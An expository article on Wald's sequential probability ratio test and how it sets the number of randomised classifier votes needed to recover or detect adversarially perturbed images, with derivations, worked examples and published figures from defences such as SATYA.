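# The Sequential Probability Ratio Test for Classifier Labels and Adversarial-Example Detection

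## Why a classifier is sampled many times for one input

The sequential probability ratio test (SPRT) is a statistical procedure for choosing between two hypotheses, which Abraham Wald devised in the 1940s. The user checks the evidence after each observation and stops once it is strong enough, instead of fixing the number of observations in advance as in a conventional test. Since about 2017, computer scientists have applied the SPRT to neural networks that label images. They run the network repeatedly on slightly altered copies of one image, or run slightly altered copies of the network on the same image, count the resulting labels as votes, and use the test to decide when to stop. The first such work was a defence against adversarial examples, which are inputs slightly and deliberately altered so that the network mislabels them.

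### Classifiers and adversarial examples

A classifier takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns one label from a fixed list. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes the usual neural-network classifier, which computes a raw score for each label and then applies a function called softmax to turn the scores into numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. People read these numbers as probabilities, or as the network's confidence. The classifier returns the label with the largest number. No step is random, so the same image gives the same label every time, and repeated runs are informative only if something changes slightly between them.

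We can treat every possible image as a point in a space with one dimension per colour value. For CaffeNet, an image classifier common in the early work, this space has 227 × 227 × 3, or 154,587, dimensions. The classifier divides the space into regions, one per label, and the decision boundary is the surface where regions meet. An attack moves an image across that surface while changing it as little as possible. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) describes pairs of images that look identical to the human eye but receive different labels.

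*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba et al., 2013) introduced the term "adversarial example" and compared crafted changes to images with random noise. The images came from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. Crafted changes averaging about 0.06 per pixel reduced a small network's accuracy to 0%. Random noise about sixteen times as large made the digits barely readable but left accuracy at 51%. The loss of accuracy therefore depended far more on the direction of the change than on its size.

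*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gave a simple account of why small crafted changes to an input affect a classifier more than random ones. If a score is a weighted sum of *n* pixel values, with weights of average size *m*, an attacker who knows the weights can raise the score by ε*mn* by shifting every pixel by a tiny amount ε in the right direction. Random shifts mostly cancel, so their expected effect is zero and their typical effect grows only with the square root of *n*. For an input the size of CaffeNet's, the crafted change is more effective by a factor of roughly 390. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that real networks, though not linear, are linear enough for the same thing to happen.

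The confidence score does not reveal the attack either. On MNIST, one network that Goodfellow and colleagues attacked mislabelled 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

Five attacks come up repeatedly in the literature on voting defences:

- The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow and colleagues, takes a single step, moving every pixel by the same small amount in whichever direction increases the network's error.
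- The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), from Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, changes only a few influential pixels; on MNIST it succeeded 97% of the time while altering 4.02% of the input values on average.
- DeepFool, from Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, looks for the nearest decision boundary, steps towards it until the label flips, and then stops.
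- The Carlini-Wagner attack treats the problem as an optimisation, searching for a very small change that still produces the label the attacker wants.
- Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, promoted as a general test of robustness, starts from a random point near the image and takes many small FGSM-style steps, pulling the image back inside a fixed limit after each one.

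FGSM is fast but weak. According to *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), later work showed that it underestimates a network's worst-case vulnerability. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) notes that PGD has become the standard benchmark attack.

### Why random changes can undo an attack

An attacker who wants the smallest possible change has no reason to go far past the decision boundary. DeepFool, the clearest example, finds a change that reaches the boundary, then multiplies it by 1.02 to make sure the image crosses. On CaffeNet, the Euclidean length of these changes was about 0.3% of the image's own, compared with 3.5% for FGSM. The attacked image is therefore just inside the wrong region, and a small random change may move it back into the correct one.

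How often a random nudge restores the old label depends on the shape of the boundary. If the boundary were flat near the attacked image, every nudge that crossed back to the old label would be matched by an equally likely nudge in the opposite direction, deeper into the wrong region. Fewer than half of the altered copies could then regain the old label, and a majority vote would still be wrong. For the majority to be right, the wrong region has to be something like a thin pocket with the old label on most sides. Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples as lying in "pockets" that random sampling rarely finds.

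In *Mitigating Evasion Attacks to Deep Neural Networks via Region-based Classification*, Cao and Gong (2017) took an MNIST image of a zero and used three variants of the Carlini-Wagner attack to make the classifier label it as each of the nine other digits. They then sampled 10,000 random points around the original and each attacked version, changing every pixel by up to 0.3 on a 0-to-1 scale, and ran the classifier on all of them. The classifier labeled almost every point around the original as a zero. It also labeled a majority of the points as zeros around most of the attacked versions. This experiment used only one image, so it is more an illustration than a measurement, but it fits the idea that adversarial examples lie in small pockets of wrongly labeled points.

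Raj, Pullum and colleagues (2017), in *SATYA*, ran a larger check, with 1,000 DeepFool images for each of two networks. They sampled points at a fixed distance from the attacked image and took the most common label. The distance turned out to matter a great deal:

| Sampling distance | Correct label, CaffeNet | Correct label, GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.7% | 6.7% |
| 200 | 58.3% | 33.2% |
| 500 | 92.6% | 94.0% |
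| 1000 | 90.8% | 97.0% |
| 5000 | 64.1% | 83.7% |

Nearly all the samples stay in the pocket at short distances, while at very long distances they spread into the regions of unrelated labels. Plain voting works well across a wide range of distances in between, at least against DeepFool.

Some attacks leave an image close to the decision boundary, but the definition of an adversarial example does not require this. *The Odds are Odd* (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, 2019) reports that unstructured noise typically fails to give a workable trade-off between recovering labels and losing overall accuracy. Noise still partly reversed attacks, and the paper's detector relies on that effect. The default attack was PGD, which probably explains some of why noise worked less well. PGD raises the network's error as far as it can within its limit, instead of stopping near a boundary. An attacker can also deliberately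 move an image deeper into the wrong region by making a larger change.

### Votes and the vote share

A vote is the label from one run of the classifier on a randomly altered input, or from one randomly altered copy of the classifier. The vote share of a label is the probability that a random vote goes to it, which can only be estimated from a sample of votes. An experimenter who collects 100 votes and finds 63 for "cat" estimates its vote share at 0.63, but another 100 votes would probably give a slightly different estimate. The vote share also differs from softmax confidence, which comes from a single run on a single input.

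The standard model treats votes as tosses of a biased coin, or Bernoulli trials in statistical language. Pick a label, call its vote share *p*, and count each vote as heads if it goes to that label and tails otherwise. The model needs two things: *p* must stay the same from vote to vote, and no vote may depend on the others. Both hold if the experimenter draws every alteration afresh from the same distribution and leaves everything else alone. The probability of exactly *k* heads in *n* votes is then

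$$\binom{n}{k}\,p^k(1-p)^{n-k},$$

where the first factor counts the orders in which *k* heads can occur.

Researchers use votes for three different jobs, and each turns into a different question about a vote share.

To recover the right label, the defence finds the label with the largest vote share around the input and outputs it in place of the label from the single run. The votes can identify the most common label nearby, but whether that label is correct depends on whether the image lies in a small pocket of the wrong label surrounded by the right one.

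Detecting that an input is adversarial is easier than recovering its correct label. The label change rate, the share of random alterations that change the classifier's original label, only has to be higher than it is for clean inputs, and can be far below one half. *Detecting Adversarial Samples for Deep Neural Networks through Mutation Testing* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2018) reports that very mild alterations changed the labels of clean MNIST images 0.13% of the time and those of attacked images roughly 5% to 10% of the time. These rates are easy to tell apart, even though a majority vote at that noise level would correct almost none of the attacked images' labels. But detection only flags an input, and Cao and Gong objected that a person would probably have to label the flagged inputs by hand, which is impractical for a self-driving car.

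Certifying a label means proving that no change to the input up to a stated size can alter it. A failed attack does not prove this, because a better attack might succeed. Carlini and Wagner note that a successful attack gives an upper bound on a network's robustness, while a proof gives a lower bound and is much harder to obtain. Randomised smoothing gives an input the label that the classifier assigns most often to copies of it with random noise added. It makes such proofs possible when a high enough share of the noisy copies receive that label.

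### Two hypotheses and two kinds of error

All three jobs involve deciding, from a limited number of votes, whether a vote share is above or below some threshold. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson introduced the usual framework for such decisions in 1933. A statistician states two competing hypotheses and keeps track of both possible errors, which are choosing the first when the second is true and the reverse.

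Suppose a classifier labels randomly altered copies of an attacked image only "cat" or "dog", and each label counts as one vote. The first hypothesis is that the vote share of "cat" is 0.6, and the second is that it is 0.4. The experimenter collects 100 votes and accepts the first hypothesis if "cat" has more than 50, and the second otherwise.

If the true vote share is 0.6, the rule is wrong whenever "cat" gets 50 votes or fewer. Summing the formula above for *k* from 0 to 50 gives a probability of 2.7%. If the true share is 0.4, the rule is wrong when "cat" gets 51 votes or more, which has a probability of 1.7%. The two probabilities differ only because a tie counts against "cat". The limits a user sets on these probabilities are usually called alpha, for wrongly rejecting the first hypothesis, and beta, for wrongly rejecting the second. A user who set both limits at 5% could accept this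 test.

Moving the threshold makes one error less likely and the other more likely. If the rule required at least 55 votes for "cat", the chance of wrongly accepting "cat" would drop to 0.17%, but the chance of wrongly rejecting it would rise to 13%. That can be worthwhile, for instance when a missed attack does much more harm than a false alarm. To lower both error rates, the experimenter needs more votes. With 200 votes and a simple majority, the 2.7% chance of error falls to about 0.26%.

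### What a fixed number of votes costs

Each vote is a full run of the network, so 100 votes take about 100 times the computation of an ordinary classification. Running them in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the computation. Cao and Gong used 10,000 runs per image in their measurement, which is feasible for a study but far too much computation for most working systems.

The bigger difficulty is that no single number of votes suits every image. If the vote share of "cat" is 0.9, a majority of three votes is wrong 2.8% of the time, about as often as a majority of 100 votes at a share of 0.6. Running the classifier 100 times on such an image would nearly waste the other 97 runs. If the share is 0.51, a majority of 100 votes is wrong about 46% of the time, and reducing the error to 2.7% takes more than 9,000 votes.

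Real images vary widely in how many votes they need. Raj and colleagues let the SPRT choose the number of votes for each image, with a cap of 2,000. About half of the attacked CaffeNet images needed no more than 200 votes, and a small fraction needed over 1,000. Much of the variation was associated with the network's confidence in the original, unattacked image. Attacked images took more than five times as many votes when that confidence was between 0.4 and 0.6 as when it was above 0.8. A defender who receives only the attacked image knows neither the original confidence nor the vote share, and so has no sound way to choose the right number of votes before the voting starts.

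## How the sequential probability ratio test decides

A defender can't know in advance how many votes an image needs, so it is natural to watch the count and stop once the result looks clear. The stopping rule must then account for every earlier point at which the voting could have stopped, which an ordinary significance test doesn't do.

### Stopping at the first significant result

Suppose a defender uses a significance test at the 5% level to check whether the vote share of "cat" differs from one half. If the share is exactly one half and the defender tests once, after a number of votes chosen beforehand, the defender will wrongly find a difference at most 5% of the time. If the defender instead repeats the test after every vote and stops at the first significant result, every vote adds another chance of stopping on a false result.

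Statistics in Seattle's *Weekend at Bernoulli's* (2014) simulated this procedure with a fair coin to reproduce a table that Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated in 1969. With 10,000 runs for each maximum number of tosses, the procedure gave a false result within 50 tosses in about 17% of runs, within 100 in 23%, and within 150 in 26%.

*Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) points out that with no maximum number of tosses, a false result is bound to come eventually. After *n* tosses, the test reports a difference if one side of the coin leads the other by more than about 2√*n*, which is 20 for 100 tosses. A fair coin's lead also tends to grow like √*n*, but it has occasional larger swings, and eventually one of them exceeds any fixed multiple of √*n*. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) examined a stricter rule that also waits until the sample is large enough to detect an effect of the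 size seen so far. The rule's error rate was still more than double the intended one with 10,000 observations.

One fix is to make each test stricter. Gluud and Thorlund (2025), in *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, recount how McPherson explained this to doctors running clinical trials. Ten tests on accumulating data raise a 5% error rate to nearly 20%, and a threshold of 1.07% for each test brings the total back to 5%. But the user must choose the number of tests in advance. A defender who tests after every vote therefore has to set a maximum number of votes, and a higher maximum makes every test stricter, even for images that need only a few votes.

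### The wartime problem

Wald's solution came from weapons testing. The US Navy wanted to compare two projectile designs by firing them in pairs and scoring each pair 1 or 0 by which design did better. These scores have the same form as votes for or against a label. In Milton Friedman's account, quoted in QuantEcon's *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman*, the standard advice was to fire a set number of rounds, say 1,000, and prefer the first design if it won more than 53% of them and the second if the first won less than 47%. Captain Garret Schuyler objected that this was wasteful because an experienced ordnance officer could often see the answer after a few hundred rounds.

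Friedman and W. Allen Wallis, of Columbia University's Statistical Research Group, tried to turn the captain's remark into a rule and then took the problem to Wald. Conversable Economist's *Lessons from World War II Statisticians* (2020) quotes Wallis's recollection that Wald was unenthusiastic at the first meeting. The next day, Wald phoned to say that such tests might exist but would probably be less powerful than the existing ones. A day later he phoned again to say that they did exist, that they were more powerful, and that he could explain how to make them. Wald published the theory in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945), followed by his book *Sequential Analysis* (1947).

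### The rule

The test compares two specific values of the vote share. Under the first hypothesis, H₀, the share of a chosen label is *p*₀, and under the second, H₁, it is *p*₁, with *p*₁ the larger. After *n* votes, *s* of them for the label, the likelihood ratio is the probability of those votes under H₁ divided by their probability under H₀:

$$\Lambda_n=\frac{p_1^{\,s}\,(1-p_1)^{\,n-s}}{p_0^{\,s}\,(1-p_0)^{\,n-s}}.$$

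The factor that counts the possible orders of the votes is the same under both hypotheses, so it cancels.

The ratio starts at 1. Each vote for the label multiplies it by *p*₁/*p*₀, which is greater than 1, and each vote for anything else multiplies it by (1−*p*₁)/(1−*p*₀), which is less than 1. The user picks limits α and β for the two error rates and computes an upper threshold *A* and a lower threshold *B*:

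$$A=\frac{1-\beta}{\alpha},\qquad B=\frac{\beta}{1-\alpha}.$$

If the ratio is at least *A*, the user stops and accepts H₁. If it is at most *B*, the user stops and accepts H₀. Otherwise the user takes another vote. With both error limits at 5%, *A* is 19 and *B* is 1/19, so the user keeps taking votes until the observed votes are at least 19 times as probable under one hypothesis as under the other.

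Neyman and Pearson had already shown that, for a fixed sample size and a given α, comparing this ratio with a single cut-off gives the smallest possible β. Wald instead used two cut-offs and continued sampling while the ratio was between them.

In practice a program adds logarithms instead of multiplying ratios, so each vote moves a running total up or down by a fixed amount. The upward and downward amounts can differ greatly. For example, a defender who counts label changes might test a rate of 5% against a rate of 10%. A change then doubles the ratio and an unchanged label multiplies it by 0.947, so it takes about 13 unchanged labels to cancel one change.

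### Where the thresholds come from

The formulas for *A* and *B* follow from summing the probabilities of all the vote sequences on which the test can stop. The symbols α′ and β′ denote the test's actual error rates, as opposed to the limits α and β that the user asked for.

Take any sequence of votes that ends with the test accepting H₁. The ratio at that moment is at least *A*, so the sequence is at least *A* times as probable under H₁ as under H₀. The same holds for every other sequence that ends this way. No two of them can happen in the same run, since the test stops only once, so we can add up their probabilities. Under H₁ the sum is the probability of correctly accepting H₁, or 1−β′. Under H₀ it is the probability of wrongly accepting H₁, or α′. Therefore

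$$1-\beta' \;\ge\; A\,\alpha'.$$

Sequences that end with the test accepting H₀ have a ratio of at most *B*. Adding up their probabilities gives β′ under H₁ and 1−α′ under H₀, so

$$\beta' \;\le\; B\,(1-\alpha').$$

Both inequalities are exact. They would be equalities if the ratio always landed on a threshold when the test stopped. Wald's formulas come from treating them as equalities, replacing α′ and β′ with the desired α and β, and solving for *A* and *B*.

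But the ratio moves in jumps, and the last vote usually carries it past the threshold. Wald's formulas don't account for this overshoot, so the actual error rates are only approximately α and β.

What remains exact is weaker. Since 1−β′ can't exceed 1, the first inequality gives α′ ≤ 1/*A* = α/(1−β). The second gives β′ ≤ *B* = β/(1−α) in the same way. With both limits at 5%, neither error rate can exceed 5.26%. There is also a bound on the sum. Substituting Wald's thresholds into the two inequalities and clearing the fractions gives

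$$\alpha'(1-\beta)\le\alpha(1-\beta'),\qquad \beta'(1-\alpha)\le\beta(1-\alpha').$$

When we add these inequalities, αβ′ and α′β cancel, which leaves α′ + β′ ≤ α + β. One error rate may therefore exceed its limit, but only if the other is below its own.

The argument also assumes that the test always ends. If some runs never produced an answer, the probability of accepting H₁ when it is true would be less than 1−β′. *The sequential probability ratio test* (2003), a set of MIT lecture notes, proves that endless runs have probability zero. Whatever the earlier votes were, a long enough streak of votes for the label pushes the ratio over *A*. Suppose a streak of *m* votes is always enough and has probability *q*. Each new block of *m* votes then ends the test with probability at least *q*, so the probability of surviving *j* blocks is at most (1−*q*)ʲ, which shrinks towards zero as *j* grows.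 This holds for any true vote share above 0, including shares that match neither hypothesis, but it doesn't limit the length of an individual run.

### A case worked by hand

In the "cat" and "dog" example, *p*₀ = 0.4, *p*₁ = 0.6 and both limits are 5%. A vote for "cat" multiplies the ratio by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. A vote for "dog" multiplies it by 0.4/0.6, which cancels a vote for "cat". The ratio is therefore 1.5 raised to the power of the lead, meaning the votes for "cat" minus the votes for "dog". On the logarithmic scale, each vote is a step of ln 1.5, about 0.405, and the thresholds are at plus and minus ln 19, about 2.944. A lead of 7 comes to 2.84, just short of the threshold, and a lead of 8 comes to 3.24, so the test stops when either label leads by 8.

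A run might go like this:

| Vote | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | cat | cat | dog | cat | cat | cat | dog | cat | cat | cat | cat | cat |
| Lead of "cat" | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Ratio | 1.5 | 2.3 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 3.4 | 5.1 | 3.4 | 5.1 | 7.6 | 11.4 | 17.1 | 25.6 |

After vote 11 the ratio is 17.1, just below the threshold of 19. Vote 12 takes it to 25.6, and the test accepts the hypothesis that the share of "cat" is 0.6. The overshoot is the gap between 19 and 25.6.

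Whenever *p*₀ and *p*₁ are equally far from one half, the test reduces to this kind of rule: stop when one side leads by *k*. We can then calculate the error rate exactly. Suppose the true share of "cat" is *p*, and take any sequence of votes that ends with "cat" ahead by *k*. Swapping every vote gives a mirror-image sequence of the same length that ends with "dog" ahead by *k*. The first sequence has exactly *k* more votes for "cat", and *k* fewer for "dog", than its mirror image, so it is (*p*/(1−*p*))ᵏ times as probable, whatever the length of the run. Adding up over all such pairs gives the probability that "cat" wins:

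$$P(\text{cat wins})=\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{k}}.$$

This is the solution to the gambler's ruin problem, in which two players start with *k* coins each and bet one coin per round until one of them has none left. For *p* = 0.4 and *k* = 8, "cat" wins with probability 1/(1 + 1.5⁸), or about 3.8%. By symmetry, "dog" wrongly wins just as often when the share is 0.6. Both error rates are below the 5% limit because of the overshoot. A required lead of 7 would give 5.5%, so 8 is the smallest lead that works.

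Because the hypotheses 0.6 and 0.4 are mirror images, each "dog" vote cancels one "cat" vote, and only the surplus counts. A lead of 8 after 8 votes is therefore as strong evidence for 0.6 over 0.4 as a lead of 8 after 80 votes, although "cat" has 100% of the votes in the first case and 55% in the second. A RAND memorandum that Bussgang co-wrote derives a related property of Wald's test, that the final decision carries all the evidence about which hypothesis is true, regardless of when the test stopped.

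That holds only if one of the two hypotheses is true. Real vote shares can take any value, and the same formula gives the result for each of them:

| True share of "cat" | Probability that the test accepts 0.6 |
|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.1% |
| 0.40 | 3.8% |
| 0.45 | 16.7% |
| 0.50 | 50.0% |
| 0.55 | 83.3% |
| 0.60 | 96.2% |
| 0.70 | 99.9% |

Errors are rarer when the share is below 0.4 or above 0.6 than when it equals either value, so a user can treat the test as a choice between "at most 0.4" and "at least 0.6". The test has no error guarantee between the two values, in the interval called the indifference region. For example, at a share of 0.55, "cat" is the more common label, but the test accepts 0.4 about one time in six.

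### How much overshoot matters

In the example, overshoot made both errors rarer than the user had asked for, but it can also push one of them above its limit. Suppose the hypotheses are 1/3 and 2/3, so that each vote doubles or halves the ratio, and the user asks for α = 10% and β = 20%. Wald's formulas put the upper threshold at 8 and the lower one at 2/9. The ratio reaches exactly 8 at a lead of 3 votes. In the other direction, a lead of 2 brings it only to 1/4, slightly above 2/9, so the test again stops at a lead of 3, where the ratio is 1/8. The gambler's-ruin formula then gives 1/(1 + 2³), or 11.1%, for both errors. This exceeds the 10% limit on the first error, though it is far below the 20% limit on the second.

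Wald knew about the problem and thought it minor. In passages of his book that QuantEcon quotes, he argued that his formulas do not appreciably increase either error rate, and that their real disadvantage is that the test may take more observations than necessary. QuantEcon's simulation fits this view, with actual error rates of 1.2% and 2.2% against limits of 5% and 10%. The two hypotheses were so different that the test took 1.59 observations on average, and such large steps also make the overshoot large.

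Fischer and Ramdas (2024), in *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot*, object that Wald's formulas guarantee neither error limit individually, although software packages use them by default and many applications require at least a firm limit on α. A simple remedy is to use 1/α and β as the thresholds, because the exact inequalities then give α′ ≤ α and β′ ≤ β. For limits of 5%, the thresholds move only from 19 and 1/19 to 20 and 1/20. In the "cat" and "dog" example, the required lead is still 8, so the guarantee doesn't make the test longer. In the example with limits of 10% and 20%, the upper threshold rises from 8 to 10, so the test needs a lead of 4 before it accepts the larger share, and α′ drops below 10%.

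These thresholds also help explain why checking after every vote does no harm. If H₀ is true, the next vote leaves the ratio unchanged on average. With a share of 0.4, the vote multiplies the ratio by 1.5 with probability 0.4 and by 2/3 with probability 0.6, so the average multiplier is exactly 1. A quantity that starts at 1, never goes negative and has no upward tendency rarely becomes large. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the ratio ever reaches 1/α, even in an unlimited run, is at most α.

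The safer thresholds still leave some of the permitted error unused, and Fischer and Ramdas devised a way to use part of it. They cut the ratio off at the threshold, which changes no decision but lowers its average under H₀ to slightly below 1. They then multiply each new factor by a number just large enough to bring the average back up, so the ratio reaches the threshold sooner. In their simulations with normally distributed data, this method met both error limits and needed fewer observations than Wald's formulas. The improvement would probably be smaller for votes. It was small in the paper's one experiment with yes-or-no data, on sampling without replacement, because the ratio overshot the threshold only slightly.

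### What Wald and Wolfowitz proved

In *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, Wald and Wolfowitz (1948) proved Wald's conjecture that no other test does better on average. When observations are independent and identically distributed, any other test of H₀ against H₁ whose two error rates are both no higher than an SPRT's needs at least as many observations on average as that SPRT, whether H₀ or H₁ is true. This holds even if the other test is not sequential.

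The MIT notes call this unexpectedly strong. At the same error rates, no other test can finish sooner on average under H₁, even by running longer under H₀.

The proof assigns a loss to each observation and to each kind of wrong decision, and a prior probability to each hypothesis. After every observation, the policy with the lowest expected total loss depends only on the updated probability of H₁. It continues sampling while that probability is in some middle interval and stops once it leaves. The updated probability rises and falls with the likelihood ratio, so this policy is an SPRT. Wald and Wolfowitz showed in effect that every SPRT minimizes the expected total loss for some choice of losses, whichever prior probabilities we choose. A rival test with no higher error rates therefore can't have a lower average number of observations, weighted by those probabilities. Putting almost all the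 weight on H₀ proves the half of the theorem about the average number of observations under H₀, and the same argument works for H₁.

Skibinsky (1963), in *Notes on the Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, found and repaired some gaps in the original argument, so the theorem still holds. One step required the optimal policy to end with probability 1, but the natural way to show this relied on the conclusion of that same step.

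The theorem compares tests using the error rates the SPRT actually has, which may differ from the ones the user asked for. In the "cat" and "dog" example, requiring a lead of 8 is optimal among tests with error rates of at most 3.8%. A user who would accept 5% can shorten the average run slightly by choosing the required lead at random before the voting starts, with a 0.7 probability of 7 and a 0.3 probability of 8. Both error rates are then almost exactly 5%.

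The theorem also covers only the case where one of the two hypotheses is true. If the true share lies between them, the SPRT may not be the quickest test, and Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Sequential probability ratio test* notes that it can even need more observations on average than a fixed-size test with the same error rates. At a share of 0.5 in the example, the lead has no tendency to move either way, so only chance can carry it to 8 and end the test. A defender may well meet such images, since an attacked image's vote share need not be near 0.4 or 0.6.

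Jack Kiefer and Lionel Weiss therefore posed the problem of finding the test that, for given error rates at the two hypotheses, has the smallest worst-case average number of observations over all possible shares. Gary Lorden's 1976 solution runs two tests side by side. For hypotheses of 0.4 and 0.6, one tests 0.4 and the other tests 0.6, both against an intermediate value such as 0.5. Each test can reject only its own hypothesis. As soon as one does, the voting stops and the user accepts the other hypothesis. With a suitable intermediate value, the worst-case average comes close to the smallest possible when the permitted error rates are very small.

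## How many votes the test needs

The number of votes an SPRT takes varies from run to run, so a defender planning to use the test needs to know the average. A short equation by Wald relates this average to the test's settings and the true vote share.

### Wald's equation

Each vote moves the logarithm of the likelihood ratio up or down by a fixed amount, and the test stops once the total is far enough from zero. If the total has to reach 3 and each vote adds 0.1 on average, it should take about 30 votes. Wald's equation makes this precise. Writing *N* for the number of votes,

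$$E[N]=\frac{E[\text{final log ratio}]}{E[\text{change in log ratio per vote}]}.$$

This is not obvious, because the last vote is always the one that carried the total over a threshold, so it isn't typical. Coad (2020) proves it in *Topics in the Design of Experiments*. In the proof, vote *k* contributes its change if the test is still running when its turn comes, and zero otherwise. Whether the test is still running depends only on the earlier votes, so vote *k* has the same average change as any other vote. Its average contribution is that average change multiplied by the probability that the test reaches vote *k*. Adding up these probabilities for every *k* gives the average number of votes.

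The final log ratio is close to one of the two thresholds, and the error rates give the probability of each. If H₁ is true, then

$$E_1[N]\approx\frac{(1-\beta)\ln\frac{1-\beta}{\alpha}+\beta\ln\frac{\beta}{1-\alpha}}{p_1\ln\frac{p_1}{p_0}+(1-p_1)\ln\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0}}.$$

The formula is approximate only because it ignores overshoot. Coad also proves that no test with error rates α and β can use fewer votes on average than the right-hand side.

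The "cat" and "dog" test stops when one label leads by 8, and we can find the exact average number of votes it takes by applying Wald's equation to the lead. At a share of 0.6, the final lead is +8 with probability 96.2% and −8 otherwise, so it averages about 7.4. Each vote raises the lead by an average of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so the test takes 37 votes on average. A fixed-size test with the same error rates needs nearly 80. At a share of 0.9, the SPRT takes an average of 10.

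More generally, if the test stops at a lead of *k* and the leading label almost always wins, the average is close to *k*/(2*p*−1).

### The indifference region sets the cost

The defender chooses the error limits and the two hypotheses. Stricter error limits require relatively few extra votes because the stopping threshold depends on the logarithm of the limits. Cutting both limits from 5% to 0.0001% makes errors 50,000 times rarer, but the log ratio needed to stop rises only from 2.9 to 13.8.

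The width of the indifference region, *w*, matters much more. If the hypotheses are at equal distances on either side of one half and *w* is small, each vote moves the log ratio by about 2*w*. When the true share is at the upper edge of the region, votes for the label outnumber the others by an average of *w* times the total, so the log ratio rises by about 2*w*² per vote. Reaching a log ratio of *L* then takes about *L*/(2*w*²) votes. Halving the width quadruples the number of votes needed, because each vote carries half as much evidence and the average margin for the label is also half as large.

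For an image well outside the region, only the first of those effects applies, and halving the width just doubles the cost. The table gives average votes for tests with both error limits at 0.0001%:

| Hypotheses | Lead needed | Share of 0.9 | Share at the region's edge | Share of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 and 0.60 | 35 | 44 | 175 | 1,225 |
| 0.45 and 0.55 | 69 | 86 | 690 | 4,761 |
| 0.47 and 0.53 | 115 | 144 | 1,917 | 13,225 |
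| 0.49 and 0.51 | 346 | 433 | 17,300 | 119,716 |

A defender who expects mostly clear-cut images can use a fairly narrow indifference region, as long as something limits the number of votes taken on the rare close ones.

For a region of the same width, the test also needs fewer votes when the shares are far from one half. Testing a label change rate of 5% against one of 10%, with 5% error limits, takes about 159 votes on average if the rate is 5% and about 128 if it is 10%. An equally wide region centred on one half, from 0.475 to 0.525, takes about 530. This helps detection, where the rates to be compared are often small.

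### The settings published for SATYA

SATYA recovers the label of an attacked image by voting. For its test, Raj and colleagues set the hypotheses at 0.47 and 0.53, both error limits at 0.000001, and the cap at 2,000 votes. Their paper doesn't give the average number of votes needed at each vote share, but we can calculate it from these settings, ignoring the cap for now.

Each vote moves the log ratio by ln(0.53/0.47), or 0.12014, and the threshold is ln 999,999, or 13.8155. The threshold is therefore equal to 114.99 votes, so the test stops at a lead of 115 with almost no overshoot. At a share of 0.9, the test needs an average of 115/0.8, or about 144 votes. The average rises to 575 at a share of 0.6 and 1,917 at 0.53. A fixed-size test with the same error rates needs about 6,250 votes for every image, more than three times the SPRT's average even at 0.53.

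SATYA finished within 200 votes on half of the attacked CaffeNet images. To reach a lead of 115 that quickly, one label must have received at least 79% of the votes. In the few runs that took over 1,000 votes, the winning label received less than 56% of the votes.

Raj and colleagues also illustrate their method with an upper hypothesis of 0.51 and an error limit of 1%. If the lower hypothesis is 0.49, the required lead is again 115, so both settings describe the same test. That test errs about once in a million runs at a share of 0.53 and about once in a hundred at 0.51, so a very small error limit is informative only when the share at which it applies is also given.

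### Why the worst case lies between the hypotheses

At a share of exactly 0.5, the lead is equally likely to rise or fall with each vote, and Wald's equation reduces to zero divided by zero. The average number of votes can be found from the square of the lead instead. From a lead of *x*, the next vote makes the square either (*x*+1)² or (*x*−1)², which average *x*² + 1. The square therefore grows by 1 per vote on average, and since it equals *k*² when the test stops, the average number of votes is *k*². With SATYA's settings and no cap, that is 13,225 votes, over twice as many as the fixed-size test. About 1% of runs would take more than 52,000.

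Anderson noted in *A Modification of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test* (1960) that the SPRT takes the most observations when the user hardly cares which decision it reaches. The number peaks when the true share is close to the value at which the average change in the log ratio is zero, which is about 0.45 for hypotheses of 0.4 and 0.5.

Novikov, Novikov and Farkhshatov (2021), in *A computational approach to the Kiefer-Weiss problem*, computed the test with the smallest worst-case average for yes-or-no data and compared it with the SPRT and the fixed-size test. These are their figures for hypotheses of 0.4 and 0.5, with the true share near 0.45:

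| Both error rates | Fixed-size test | SPRT, average | Kiefer-Weiss test, average | SPRT, 99th percentile | Kiefer-Weiss test, 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 268 | 213 | 189 | 835 | 409 |
| 1% | 535 | 519 | 396 | 2,037 | 726 |
| 0.05% | 1,071 | 1,420 | 831 | 5,576 | 1,313 |

At ordinary error rates, the SPRT needs fewer votes on average than the fixed-size test, even at its worst share. It needs more there only when the error rates are below about 1%, and SATYA's limits are far below that. Novikov and colleagues consider the average tolerable but call the SPRT's 99th percentile "catastrophic" because it can be three to five times the fixed sample size. They also point out that the optimal test's answer near the worst share is no more useful than a coin flip, so a low average there has limited practical value in itself.

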